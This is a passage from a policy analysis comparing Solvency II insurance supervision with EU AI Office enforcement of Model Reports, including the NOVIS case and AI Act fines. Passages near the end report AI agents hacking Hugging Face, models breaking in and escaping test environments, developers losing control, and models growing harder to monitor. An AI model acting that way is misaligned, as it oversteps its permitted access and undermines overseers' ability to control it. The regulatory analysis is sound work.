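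OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

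Even these narrower arrangements exceed the Code in some respects. Six weeks is longer than the 20 business days the Code suggests, and Apollo will look at training and internal use, which the Code doesn't require external tests before release to cover. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the scope with them, and it could decline to renew the projects.

### Audit laws and the White House accord

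Some American states are looking for outside checks that aren't voluntary for developers, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out an audit that state law requires, and the public could report misconduct. A register could make it easier to find qualified auditors and exclude bad ones. But it wouldn't give anyone a reason to hire an auditor unless another law required an audit.

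The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 can meet its call for outside scrutiny in quite different ways. Anthropic describes the pledge as a partnership with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI says its four projects support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor normally checks a company's controls against a standard, while an evaluator may study only one model or one danger. A company could therefore keep its promise with a narrow six-week project and leave most of its safety controls unchecked by outsiders.

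## Which authorities receive the reports, and how do they review them?

An insurer sends its ORSA report to the supervisor of the country that licensed it, so at least 27 authorities in the EU read these reports. Some will be slower or more lenient than others, as the case of the Slovak insurer NOVIS showed. Only the AI Office in Brussels reads Model Reports, so no other authority routinely sees what it has missed.

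### How a supervisor reviews an ORSA report

Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive requires supervisors to review insurers' strategies, processes and reporting procedures, including the ORSA. The supervisor reads the ORSA report alongside the insurer's other filings and decides how closely to watch the firm, but doesn't approve the report.

EIOPA (2026) published revised guidelines on this review in February. They apply from 30 January 2027, and the 2015 guidelines remain in use until then. The draft from July 2025, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for revised Guidelines on supervisory review process* (2025), divides the review into three stages:

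- In the risk assessment, the supervisor reads new reports at least at a high level and gives the insurer two grades from 1 to 4. The impact class measures how much harm the insurer's failure would do, and the risk class how badly placed it is to withstand its risks.
- In the detailed review, the supervisor examines the areas that worry it most, from its own offices or by visiting the insurer.
- In the last stage, it decides whether to make the insurer change anything.

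Suppose the invented trade credit insurer reports on 11 June 2027 that the standard formula understates its risk by €16 million. The insurer is small, so it might be in impact class 1, but the gap could move it from risk class 2 to risk class 3. The supervisor would then ask for the data behind the correlation of 0.75, and might visit later. After a visit, the supervisor must send its conclusions in writing to the people who run the insurer and give them time to reply.

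A supervisor can also compare insurers, which no insurer can do from its own files. If four competitors sell the same cover and all assume a correlation of 0.25, the insurer that chose 0.75 looks like the riskiest of the five, although it may only be the most honest. A supervisor that marked down only that insurer would encourage all five to use 0.25. It would do better to ask the other four to justify their figure. The draft's instructions to treat insurers consistently and to use market-wide analyses support this approach.

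Under the draft guidelines, every insurer gets a complete review at least every three years. If an insurer reports yearly, its supervisor could therefore skim two ORSA reports before studying the third in depth. The final guidelines also specify a minimum level of engagement, according to the overview reprinted in Solvency II Association's *Solvency 2 News, March 2026* (2026), but details may have changed since the draft.

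### Groups and their colleges

When an insurance group operates in several countries, one national authority acts as group supervisor and the authorities responsible for the group's subsidiaries join it in a "college of supervisors". The group supervisor concentrates on matters that are hard to see from one country, such as transactions between group companies and the group's ability to move capital. Members should be able to explain the grades they exchange, so that the college can form a shared view.

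In April 2026, EIOPA published revised guidelines on the information that supervisory colleges exchange, with new provisions on sharing the group's ORSA report. Insurers don't have to report anything new, because supervisors will share a document they already have, under strict confidentiality rules. The guidelines apply from 30 January 2027 (EIOPA, *Final Report on revised Guidelines on the exchange of information*, 2026).

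Sharing a group's report with other supervisors can expose a mistaken assumption. In the earlier example of a group whose spare capital was trapped in one country, the group supervisor might accept the parent's claim that it could move the money elsewhere. The authority in that country would know that it couldn't, but could correct the claim only if it had seen the report.

The draft review guidelines also describe joint inspections by two or more national supervisors, with EIOPA taking part where relevant. The team writes joint conclusions, and the supervisor of the insurer's home country then writes the report and decides what to do. That supervisor may disregard the joint conclusions if it tells the other team members why.

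### What EIOPA can and cannot do

In its *Questions and answers on the non-compliance of the National Bank of Slovakia*, EIOPA describes itself as a "coordinator or mediator" and says that national authorities are responsible for direct supervision.

EIOPA's milder tools are guidelines, recommendations and peer reviews. National authorities must respond to a recommendation in the same way as to guidelines. If an authority refuses to follow a recommendation, EIOPA publishes the refusal and may publish the authority's reasons. In a peer review, a team of EIOPA and national staff examines how supervisors in different countries apply the same rules.

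If EIOPA believes that a national supervisor is breaking EU law, it can investigate under Article 17 of its founding regulation and recommend a remedy. The supervisor then has ten working days to say what it will do. If the supervisor doesn't comply, the European Commission can issue a formal opinion.

If that fails, EIOPA may in some cases give the insurer itself an order, but only where the insurer has broken a rule that applies to it directly. Much of Solvency II applies to insurers only through national law, so EIOPA cannot use its most forceful power for many of the rules it is supposed to protect.

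### NOVIS

NOVIS was a life insurer licensed in Slovakia that also sold policies in ten other European countries. The Slovak central bank, Národná banka Slovenska (NBS), supervised it. In June 2018, EIOPA set up a cooperation platform where NBS and the other countries' supervisors could discuss the company, according to EIOPA's *Národná banka Slovenska has withdrawn the authorisation from NOVIS* (2023).

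interez.sk's *Slovenská poisťovňa je krok od konkurzu* reports that NBS issued ten decisions against NOVIS between 2016 and 2022, with fines of up to €175,000. In September 2020, NBS also temporarily banned the company from selling investment-linked life insurance, its main product.

EIOPA thought this was not enough. On 30 July 2021, it recommended that NBS take further action because NOVIS had underestimated its technical provisions and, as a result, breached its capital requirements. On 9 November, EIOPA (2021) declared that NBS had not complied. It then opened an investigation into NBS, and on 17 May 2022 EIOPA (2022) concluded that NBS had failed to take the necessary measures in time. It gave NBS 45 days to establish whether NOVIS had obeyed NBS's decisions. NBS was then to secure a lasting recovery or, if appropriate, withdraw NOVIS's licence.

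The Commission adopted its formal opinion on 13 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on Slovakia’s supervisory authority to take action* (2022). It found that NBS would be in breach of the Directive until it took decisive measures, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *European Commission Calls on Slovak Insurance Supervisor to Take Measures*. The opinion gave NBS four months to act.

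Národná banka Slovenska (2023) withdrew the licence on 1 June 2023, and the decision became final on 5 June. The withdrawal came 22 months after EIOPA's first recommendation and more than four months after the Commission's deadline, if that deadline is counted from 13 September.

NBS asked a court on 7 June 2023 to dissolve NOVIS and appoint a liquidator, according to Národná banka Slovenska's *NOVIS case*. In January 2025, there was still no liquidator, and EIOPA (2025) warned that customers were paying premiums to a company with no licence and only limited supervision. NBS eventually filed for NOVIS's bankruptcy, and proceedings began on 15 July 2026, interez.sk reported.

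NOVIS maintains that NBS acted unlawfully. It has also sued the Commission over access to files on the affair, according to MLex's *Slovak insurer Novis challenges EU Commission's document-access refusal* (2026). EU Reporter published a defence of NBS, arguing that EIOPA was anxious to extend its powers over cross-border insurance and that NBS had followed EU law while taking other steps to fix the problem. Solvency II leaves room for judgement about which measure to use, but another round of milder measures is hard to defend because by 2022 NBS had issued ten decisions and the company still didn't comply.

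The NOVIS case is a warning against expecting too much from a report. One of the three questions in every ORSA is whether the insurer complies with the rules on technical provisions. But the authorities already knew about the problem, and the delay came from their disagreement over what to do about it. The new rules on sharing ORSA reports wouldn't have helped much either, because they cover groups, and NOVIS was a single company selling across borders.

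In a more recent and faster case, Bulgaria's Financial Supervision Commission withdrew the licence of the insurer DallBogg in June 2026, about a year after first banning it from selling new policies abroad. 24 Chasa's *Васил Големански* reports that checks made with EIOPA's technical help had found a €280 million shortfall in the insurer's technical provisions. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that EIOPA may achieve more by joining an inspection than by criticising the supervisor afterwards.

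### Where a Model Report goes

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through the AI Office. Mistral AI in Paris and OpenAI in San Francisco therefore have the same supervisor, and neither can change that by moving its European headquarters.

The Act sets no review cycle like the insurance supervisor's, so the Office doesn't have to grade developers or complete a full review every few years. It also doesn't approve Model Reports, so a developer can release a model the same day it delivers the report. The Office could review one report much more closely than another without anyone outside the Office knowing.

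The Office could borrow the two grades from insurance. For example, it could give a high impact grade to a model that had reached a new systemic risk tier, and a high risk grade to one whose safeguards were untested. A model with both high grades would get a detailed review within weeks, while one that qualified as similarly safe or safer might need only a short check. The Office could publish the method, but not the grades, to show developers what to expect.

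Forkast reports that on 29 August 2026 the Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. This account needs confirmation because 29 August was a Saturday and the article links the start of enforcement to Article 50, which concerns transparency rather than systemic risk. If it is accurate, the Office asked for more than the providers had already submitted.

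National authorities still supervise many of the products that other companies build on these models. If a Spanish company built a recruitment tool on an American model, a Spanish authority would normally be responsible for the tool, but that authority wouldn't automatically receive the Model Report. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office for it, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

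FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI* describes the May 2026 political agreement on the Digital Omnibus as centralising more supervision in the EU AI Office, with exceptions for national authorities.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the Commission has appointed 60 members, whose two-year terms began in June 2026.

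Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Office doesn't have to investigate, but it can use its powers to do so after informing the board of member states' representatives.

An alert could contain information that no single Model Report does. For instance, if a panel member found a way around the safeguards of six developers' models, the panel could report the shared weakness before any of the developers had updated its own report. But the Act doesn't give the panel automatic access to Model Reports. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission may refuse.

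The panel has less power than EIOPA had in the NOVIS case. EIOPA could publicly declare that NBS had not complied and then involve the Commission. If the panel thinks the AI Office is too slow, Article 90 only lets it send another alert to the same office.

### Staff and workload

More than 2,000 insurers are subject to Solvency II, an average of over 70 per member state. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover only 5 to 15 developers. But in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole.

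The unit is still well short of that. It had just over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office, according to a reply from the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller. Agence Europe reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a combined 71 people in August 2026, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027. The safety unit would have only about 80 people even if it got all the new posts. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

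The Office's forty people would oversee at most 15 developers, but their workload depends on the number of models. If ten developers each released four models a year, the Office would receive 40 Model Reports. If checking each one properly took four people six weeks, the reports would require 960 person-weeks. Forty people who each worked 44 weeks a year would have 1,760 person-weeks, so the reports would take up 55% of their time. Incident reports, updates and the Office's own tests would take additional time.

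Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, about one model every five weeks, would mean roughly ten models a year. Ten developers working at that pace would produce 100 reports a year, which would take 2,400 weeks of staff time to check, more than the whole unit could provide. A unit of 100 people would have 4,400 weeks, which would be enough.

Recruitment may be as difficult as funding. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the Office had about 125 staff, reported that it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute but had not yet hired a safety unit head or a lead scientific adviser. The safety chapter's drafters urged the Commission to copy the UK institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates and approaches candidates directly.

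They had also noticed, while working with the Office, that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, so they proposed a separate foresight unit. Without one, the Office may depend on developers' own reports to learn what their next models will be able to do.

### One supervisor or many?

The drafters' account of the job market is a good argument for a single supervisor, although they didn't make it themselves. If the safety unit's 40 or so specialists were spread evenly across 27 countries, most countries would have one or two. A single person can't be an expert in all of biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. One office can also compare every developer's safety margins without first persuading other authorities to share their files.

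A single supervisor also prevents companies from choosing a country with a lenient one. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority leads many of the EU's biggest privacy cases. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The authority has denied being slow or lenient. Either way, authorities in the 26 other EU countries had to wait for its decisions, much as NOVIS's foreign customers had to wait for NBS.

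The obvious weakness is that no equivalent of EIOPA can challenge the AI Office. If the Office misreads a Model Report, no college of other supervisors has a copy in which to catch the mistake. Members of the European Parliament can ask questions, as Müller did, but they can't ask about a danger in a confidential report unless they know about it. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions, but only after someone brings a case.

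The Commission has aims besides safety. Its organisation chart for the AI Office shows the safety unit beside units that promote robotics and AI innovation. The OECD describes the Office's mandate as broader than enforcement and notes that the Office represents the Commission in international AI forums. An official who finds a serious fault in a European developer's model may have colleagues in the same Office whose job is to help European developers grow.

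Trade policy can also interfere with enforcement. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had held back a fine against Google over its advertising business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected during tariff talks with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. That delay made little difference in a case that had taken years, but a similar one could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were already on sale.

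In its 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though its role would have been mainly to coordinate. But the final Act placed the Office inside the Commission.

Sending Model Reports to 27 national authorities would be a poor solution. National authorities have conflicts of interest too, since a government may want to protect a local company or avoid an embarrassing failure. They would also compete for the same few specialists.

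Banking supervision offers a better example. Since 2014, the European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, under rules that separate this work from its monetary policy. Joint teams of ECB and national staff examine each bank. The AI Office could bring national experts into its reviews of the most dangerous models and give the scientific panel confidential access to the reports on those models. The Office would still decide, but people outside the Commission would know what it had decided and why.

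## What happens when an assessment is deficient?

A firm may send no report, a poor one, or a good one that shows it is taking too much risk. Insurance supervisors can respond to serious weaknesses by raising an insurer's capital requirement, by a little or a lot. The AI Office can demand safeguards, take a model off the market and fine its developer, but as of early December 2026 it appears to have only asked questions.

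### Missing and poor ORSA reports

An insurer that sends no ORSA report breaks national law, and the supervisor can prove the breach without judging the quality of the insurer's assessment. The supervisor will usually ask for the report first and then order the insurer to produce it. France's supervisor, the ACPR, can add a daily penalty while an insurer ignores such an order, and its sanctions committee can impose fines of up to €100 million.

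Some faults in a poor report are almost as easy to prove. EIOPA's copy of Article 45 requires an insurer to demonstrate the methods behind its assessment. If the insurer uses the volatility adjustment, which reduces the effect of short-term swings in bond prices on its solvency, it must check its compliance with the capital requirements both with and without the adjustment. A supervisor that finds only one of the two results can ask for the other. It is harder to show that a stress test was too mild. The property insurer from the earlier example could defend testing a €5 million storm instead of a €40 million one by pointing to ten years of good weather.

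The supervisor normally starts by asking for more work, such as a harsher stress test, better data or a new ORSA. If the fault lies in the insurer's governance, the supervisor can demand changes, such as hiring more risk staff or stopping the head of underwriting from also managing risk.

A weak ORSA can itself count as a governance failure. EIOPA's *DIRECTIVE 138/2009/EC (SOLVENCY II DIRECTIVE)* places the ORSA requirement, Article 45, in its section on an insurer's system of governance, and a serious departure from that section's standards is one of the grounds for demanding extra capital.

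### The capital add-on

Article 37 of the Directive lets a supervisor impose a capital add-on in exceptional circumstances, by a decision that gives reasons. EIOPA's *Statistical update CAO* sorts add-ons by the four grounds in the article:

- The insurer's risk profile departs significantly from the assumptions behind the standard formula.
- Its risk profile departs significantly from the assumptions behind its internal model.
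- Its governance departs significantly from the required standards.
- Its risk profile departs significantly from the assumptions behind the volatility adjustment or certain similar measures.

Further conditions narrow these grounds. A supervisor can use the first only if making the insurer build an internal model would be inappropriate or hasn't worked, or while the insurer is building one. A supervisor can impose a governance add-on only if the failings prevent the insurer from properly identifying, measuring or managing its risks and other measures are unlikely to fix them in time, so a badly written ORSA from a well-run insurer wouldn't qualify.

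On the first two grounds, the supervisor sets the add-on so that the SCR again meets the 99.5% standard. A governance add-on must be proportionate to the risks that the failings create, which takes more judgement because nobody can calculate those risks exactly. The supervisor reviews every add-on at least once a year and removes it once the insurer has corrected the problem. The insurer must publish the amount with a short justification.

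The grounds can overlap. According to EIOPA, one non-life insurer's add-on in 2021 was based on both the first and the third. A company that manages its risks badly may also have risks that the standard formula misses. EIOPA doesn't subdivide the governance ground, so its statistics don't show how many add-ons followed a weak ORSA.

The property insurer has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million. If its supervisor imposes an add-on of €15 million, the SCR rises to €115 million and the solvency ratio falls from 160% to 139%, although the insurer hasn't lost any money. To meet its board's limit of 130%, the insurer now needs own funds of €149.5 million, so its surplus above that limit falls from €30 million to €10.5 million.

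In the table, the add-on stays in place for three years and applies to the insurer's growth plan and to the €40 million storm in year 2.

| € million | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR with the add-on | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
| Own funds as planned | 160 | 165 | 170 | 175 |
| Ratio without the add-on | 160% | 150% | 142% | 135% |
| Ratio with the add-on | 139% | 132% | 126% | 121% |
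| Ratio with the add-on and the storm | 139% | 132% | 96% | 93% |

With the add-on, the growth plan takes the insurer below its own limit in year 2 instead of year 4. The storm would now also put the insurer in breach of the law, leaving it with €130 million to cover a requirement of €135 million. Management therefore has a strong reason to correct the fault before the first yearly review. If the supervisor then removes the add-on, the ratio in year 1 returns to 150%.

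### How far Article 45(7) protects an honest insurer

The ORSA cannot raise the SCR by itself. Article 45(7) allows changes to the SCR only under Article 37 and a few provisions on groups. If the property insurer's board concludes that the company needs €130 million, the legal requirement stays at €100 million, and the supervisor cannot adopt the board's number as the new SCR.

The supervisor can still use what it reads. For example, the invented trade credit insurer reported a €16 million gap that came from the standard formula's correlation assumption. The supervisor would have to check the data and reach its own conclusion. It could make the insurer replace some of the formula's parameters with its own, but not the correlations. It might therefore tell the insurer to develop an internal model, and impose an add-on of €16 million until the model is in place. The add-on would lower the insurer's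 ratio from 149% to 126%, and the insurer could challenge the decision in court.

Article 45(7) protects an honest insurer from an automatic increase in its capital requirement, but the supervisor can still act on what the insurer discloses. A competitor that hid the same gap would keep its ratio of 149% as long as nobody noticed. If the supervisor did notice, the competitor would have to explain why its ORSA had missed or concealed the problem, and it might also face a governance add-on.

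### A good ORSA with bad results

An excellent ORSA can still show that the insurer is short of capital. If the insurer falls short only of its board's own limit, it hasn't broken the capital rules, but the supervisor can ask how the board will respond. The law requires an insurer to tell its supervisor immediately if it breaches the SCR or risks doing so within three months. After a breach, the insurer has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan and six months to restore its own funds or reduce its risks. The supervisor can extend the six months by three, or by much more in an exceptional crisis.

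In the storm example, the property insurer would need to find €5 million or reduce its SCR by the same amount. That is manageable, and customers might never hear about it. The deadlines are much shorter if own funds fall below the Minimum Capital Requirement, normally 25% to 45% of the SCR. The insurer then has one month to submit a plan and three months to carry it out. If the plan is clearly inadequate or fails, the supervisor must withdraw the insurer's licence.

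A capital add-on can't keep every insurer from failing. An Irish company in EIOPA's figures was in liquidation from 2020 to 2022. But the supervisor can take several increasingly severe measures before an insurer runs out of money.

### From a question to a market ban

Enforcement under the AI Act also starts with mild measures, but there is no capital requirement for the Commission to raise. The table shows the Commission's main powers under the Act as adopted in 2024, which it exercises through the AI Office.

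| Article | What it provides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | It can demand safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
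| 94 | The developer has procedural rights | The Commission must normally hear the developer before it acts |
| 101 | The Commission can impose a fine | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

If a developer sends no Model Report, the Office can use Article 91 to request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. It can request the same information from a developer that never signed the Code. The Model Report format is therefore voluntary, but a developer must provide most of the contents if the Office asks for them. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

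If a model report is poor, the Office may evaluate the model itself. In the earlier example, a model scored 42% against a tier threshold of 50%, with a safety margin of 5 points. If the developer can't show why 5 points are enough, the Office can test the model after consulting the board of member states' representatives. With better tools, its testers might get a score of 51%, which is above the threshold.

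That result would give the Office reason to act under Article 93. It could demand stricter safeguards if its evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The developer might offer to add the safeguards, and the Commission could then make the offer binding and close the matter. In worse cases, the Commission could have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

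A careful report that shows too much risk should be rare at release, because a signatory is not allowed to release a model unless it finds the risk acceptable. Such a report is more likely after release, when a developer learns that criminals have found a way around its filters and updates its report. The Act has no equivalent of Article 45(7), so nothing prevents the Office from using the developer's own update as evidence for restricting the model.

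According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen told European news agencies that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. This is reasonable, but it could give developers a reason to describe their models as less dangerous. The Office would do better to treat developers that report problems early more leniently than those that hide them. The rule against misleading answers also helps if the Office can recognise such answers.

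### What the Office can do during an evaluation

According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure it runs on, as well as every level of access that the developer gives its employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

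These rights are stronger than those of the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The regulation doesn't mention a company's internal messages, but the Office could request relevant ones under Article 91.

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo Research in 2027, just after they have worked inside the companies and learned how they operate. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, so the Commission can weigh their experience against the conflict of interest. A developer may object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

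If the Commission provisionally finds a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. An insurance supervisor can similarly stop an insurer from selling new policies while it investigates. Banning a model could do a lot of damage if the provisional finding turned out to be wrong, but waiting could be worse if people were using the model to attack hospitals.

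### How large the fines can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

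Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties under the Act, failing to comply with a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It can't fine a developer for an honest mistake made despite reasonable care. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start when the conduct ends. Investigative steps interrupt the period, so a developer can't avoid a fine by answering slowly. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

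A maximum fine of €600 million may not be enough on its own to stop a developer from skipping proper tests. Suppose a new model would bring in €2 billion a year and proper testing would delay it by two months, costing about €333 million in sales. A developer that cared only about money would skip the tests unless it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above about 56% (333 divided by 600). In practice, it would also worry about its reputation and a possible ban.

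### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

Article 101 allows fines for breaching the Act, not the Code, and a signatory that breaches the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act. A signatory that tests its model thoroughly before release but sends the Model Report 30 business days late has missed the Code's deadline, but it may still have assessed and reduced the risks as Article 55 requires. If it had also skipped the tests, the Office would have a much stronger case for a fine.

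A developer that breaks the Code also loses the ability to cite it as proof of compliance, so it has to justify its approach in some other way. It may face a larger fine too, because the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Until a grace period ended in August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that hadn't yet fulfilled every commitment as acting in good faith.

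Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers that haven't signed the Code as much as those that have. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and access, because it would know less about how they worked. A non-signatory could therefore face more requests than a signatory even if its safeguards were better.

Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer, until 2 August 2027, to comply with the Act, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), which reprints a Commission announcement. Until then, the Office would struggle to fine a developer for a poor assessment of, say, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This makes the Code's exception for older reference models more troubling, because some of those models don't have to comply yet.

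### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its powers took effect on 2 August. On 31 July, officials said that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials didn't rule out a more formal follow-up.

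The first formal requests followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the requests himself. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and Forkast give 29 August, but that date can't be right for all the requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported for MLex on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

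The questions on copyright and training data went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training material and hadn't joined the Office's informal talks, Mondaq reported. Those on safety and security went to some of the most advanced developers. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a Euractiv report.

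The safety questions covered protection against theft by people or by other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, what developers did about the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. A good Model Report should already cover much of this. The Office may have wanted to check that information, or to get the same from companies that hadn't signed.

Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, but any answer they give mustn't be misleading. A developer would be unwise to rely on that here, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

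In September, the Commission told journalists that it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The power to test a model is of little use without the people and computers to do it. Whistleblowers could also reveal faults that a developer left out of its report.

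In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients of binding requests, Rhein-Zeitung reported on the 9th. On the same day, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both American companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relayed the report for The Next Web, said the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these documents insufficient. It noted that The Next Web hadn't independently confirmed the report. If the account is right, the Office has followed the order in the Act by asking informally before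 sending formal requests, and it could move on to an evaluation if the answers are still inadequate.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and safeguards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 24 November). It is also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

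Some critics find this pace too slow. An open letter from three think tanks and campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urges the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. Uuk reports that the letter also calls for the EU to verify what developers claim about their computing power and test results. Verification seems more urgent, because the EU can't fine a developer for a misleading report unless someone shows that the report was misleading.

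Four months is a short time in which to judge a new regulator, and the NOVIS case took years. But a developer can release several models in four months, so the model in question may be obsolete before a thorough investigation ends.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin reported that the summer's incidents happened during tests, and that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption leaves the Commission no authority over testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. If that exclusion covers an escape from a test environment, the Office may have no power to punish one of the most serious failures so far.

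The exemption is weaker for a model already on sale, because any test of it happens after release. Article 55 also requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, a requirement that would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. The lawyers' case is strongest for an internal model that never reaches the market. The Office might then have to argue that the incident reveals a danger in similar models that the company does sell.

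The dates are another obstacle to a fine. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect. The companies could argue that it can't punish earlier conduct. The Commission could still act on failures that continued afterwards, such as inadequate monitoring or an incomplete answer to its questions.

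### A capital charge, a fine and a ban

A €15 million capital add-on protects policyholders better than a €15 million fine because the money stays in the company, where it can pay claims. The fine would permanently cut the property insurer's own funds to €145 million. The add-on costs the insurer's investors about €1 million a year if they expect 7% more on that capital than it earns in safe investments.

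Extra capital wouldn't make a model safer, so the AI Office couldn't simply copy the add-on. A fine also leaves the model unchanged. It can encourage the developer to behave better next time, but other measures are needed for the model already on sale.

A ban stops sales, but it is a severe response to an incomplete report. Thousands of European companies may depend on the model, and the Office might hesitate to remove it over a doubtful safety margin. An EU sales ban also wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from using the model internally or selling it elsewhere. If the developer has already published the model's parameters for download, a recall can't reach every copy.

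The Office can come closest to a graduated response by requiring safeguards under Article 93. For example, it could require a developer to limit a risky feature to vetted customers, or to disconnect the model from payment systems until better tests are ready. But the Office can do this only after an evaluation raises serious concern, and that evaluation could take months. An insurance supervisor also has to investigate before it imposes a capital add-on, but the insurer's own funds protect policyholders in the meantime.

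The Office could also increase the safety margin, much as supervisors use add-ons to increase an insurer's capital requirement. With its 5-point margin, the model that scored 42% counts as 47%, just below the tier at 50%. If the developer's past tests had repeatedly understated what its models could do, the Office could ask it to add another 5 points, which would bring the total to 52% and trigger the stricter safeguards. The Office could review the extra margin every year, as supervisors do with add-ons, and drop it once the developer's tests had proved accurate.

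The Act doesn't expressly provide for such an add-on, but the developer could offer the wider margin as a commitment under Article 93, and the Commission could make it binding. A developer might well prefer this to a full investigation. The Office would have to set the extra margin by judgement, as insurance supervisors do when they decide how much extra capital to require for bad governance.

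## Do the reports change what firms decide?

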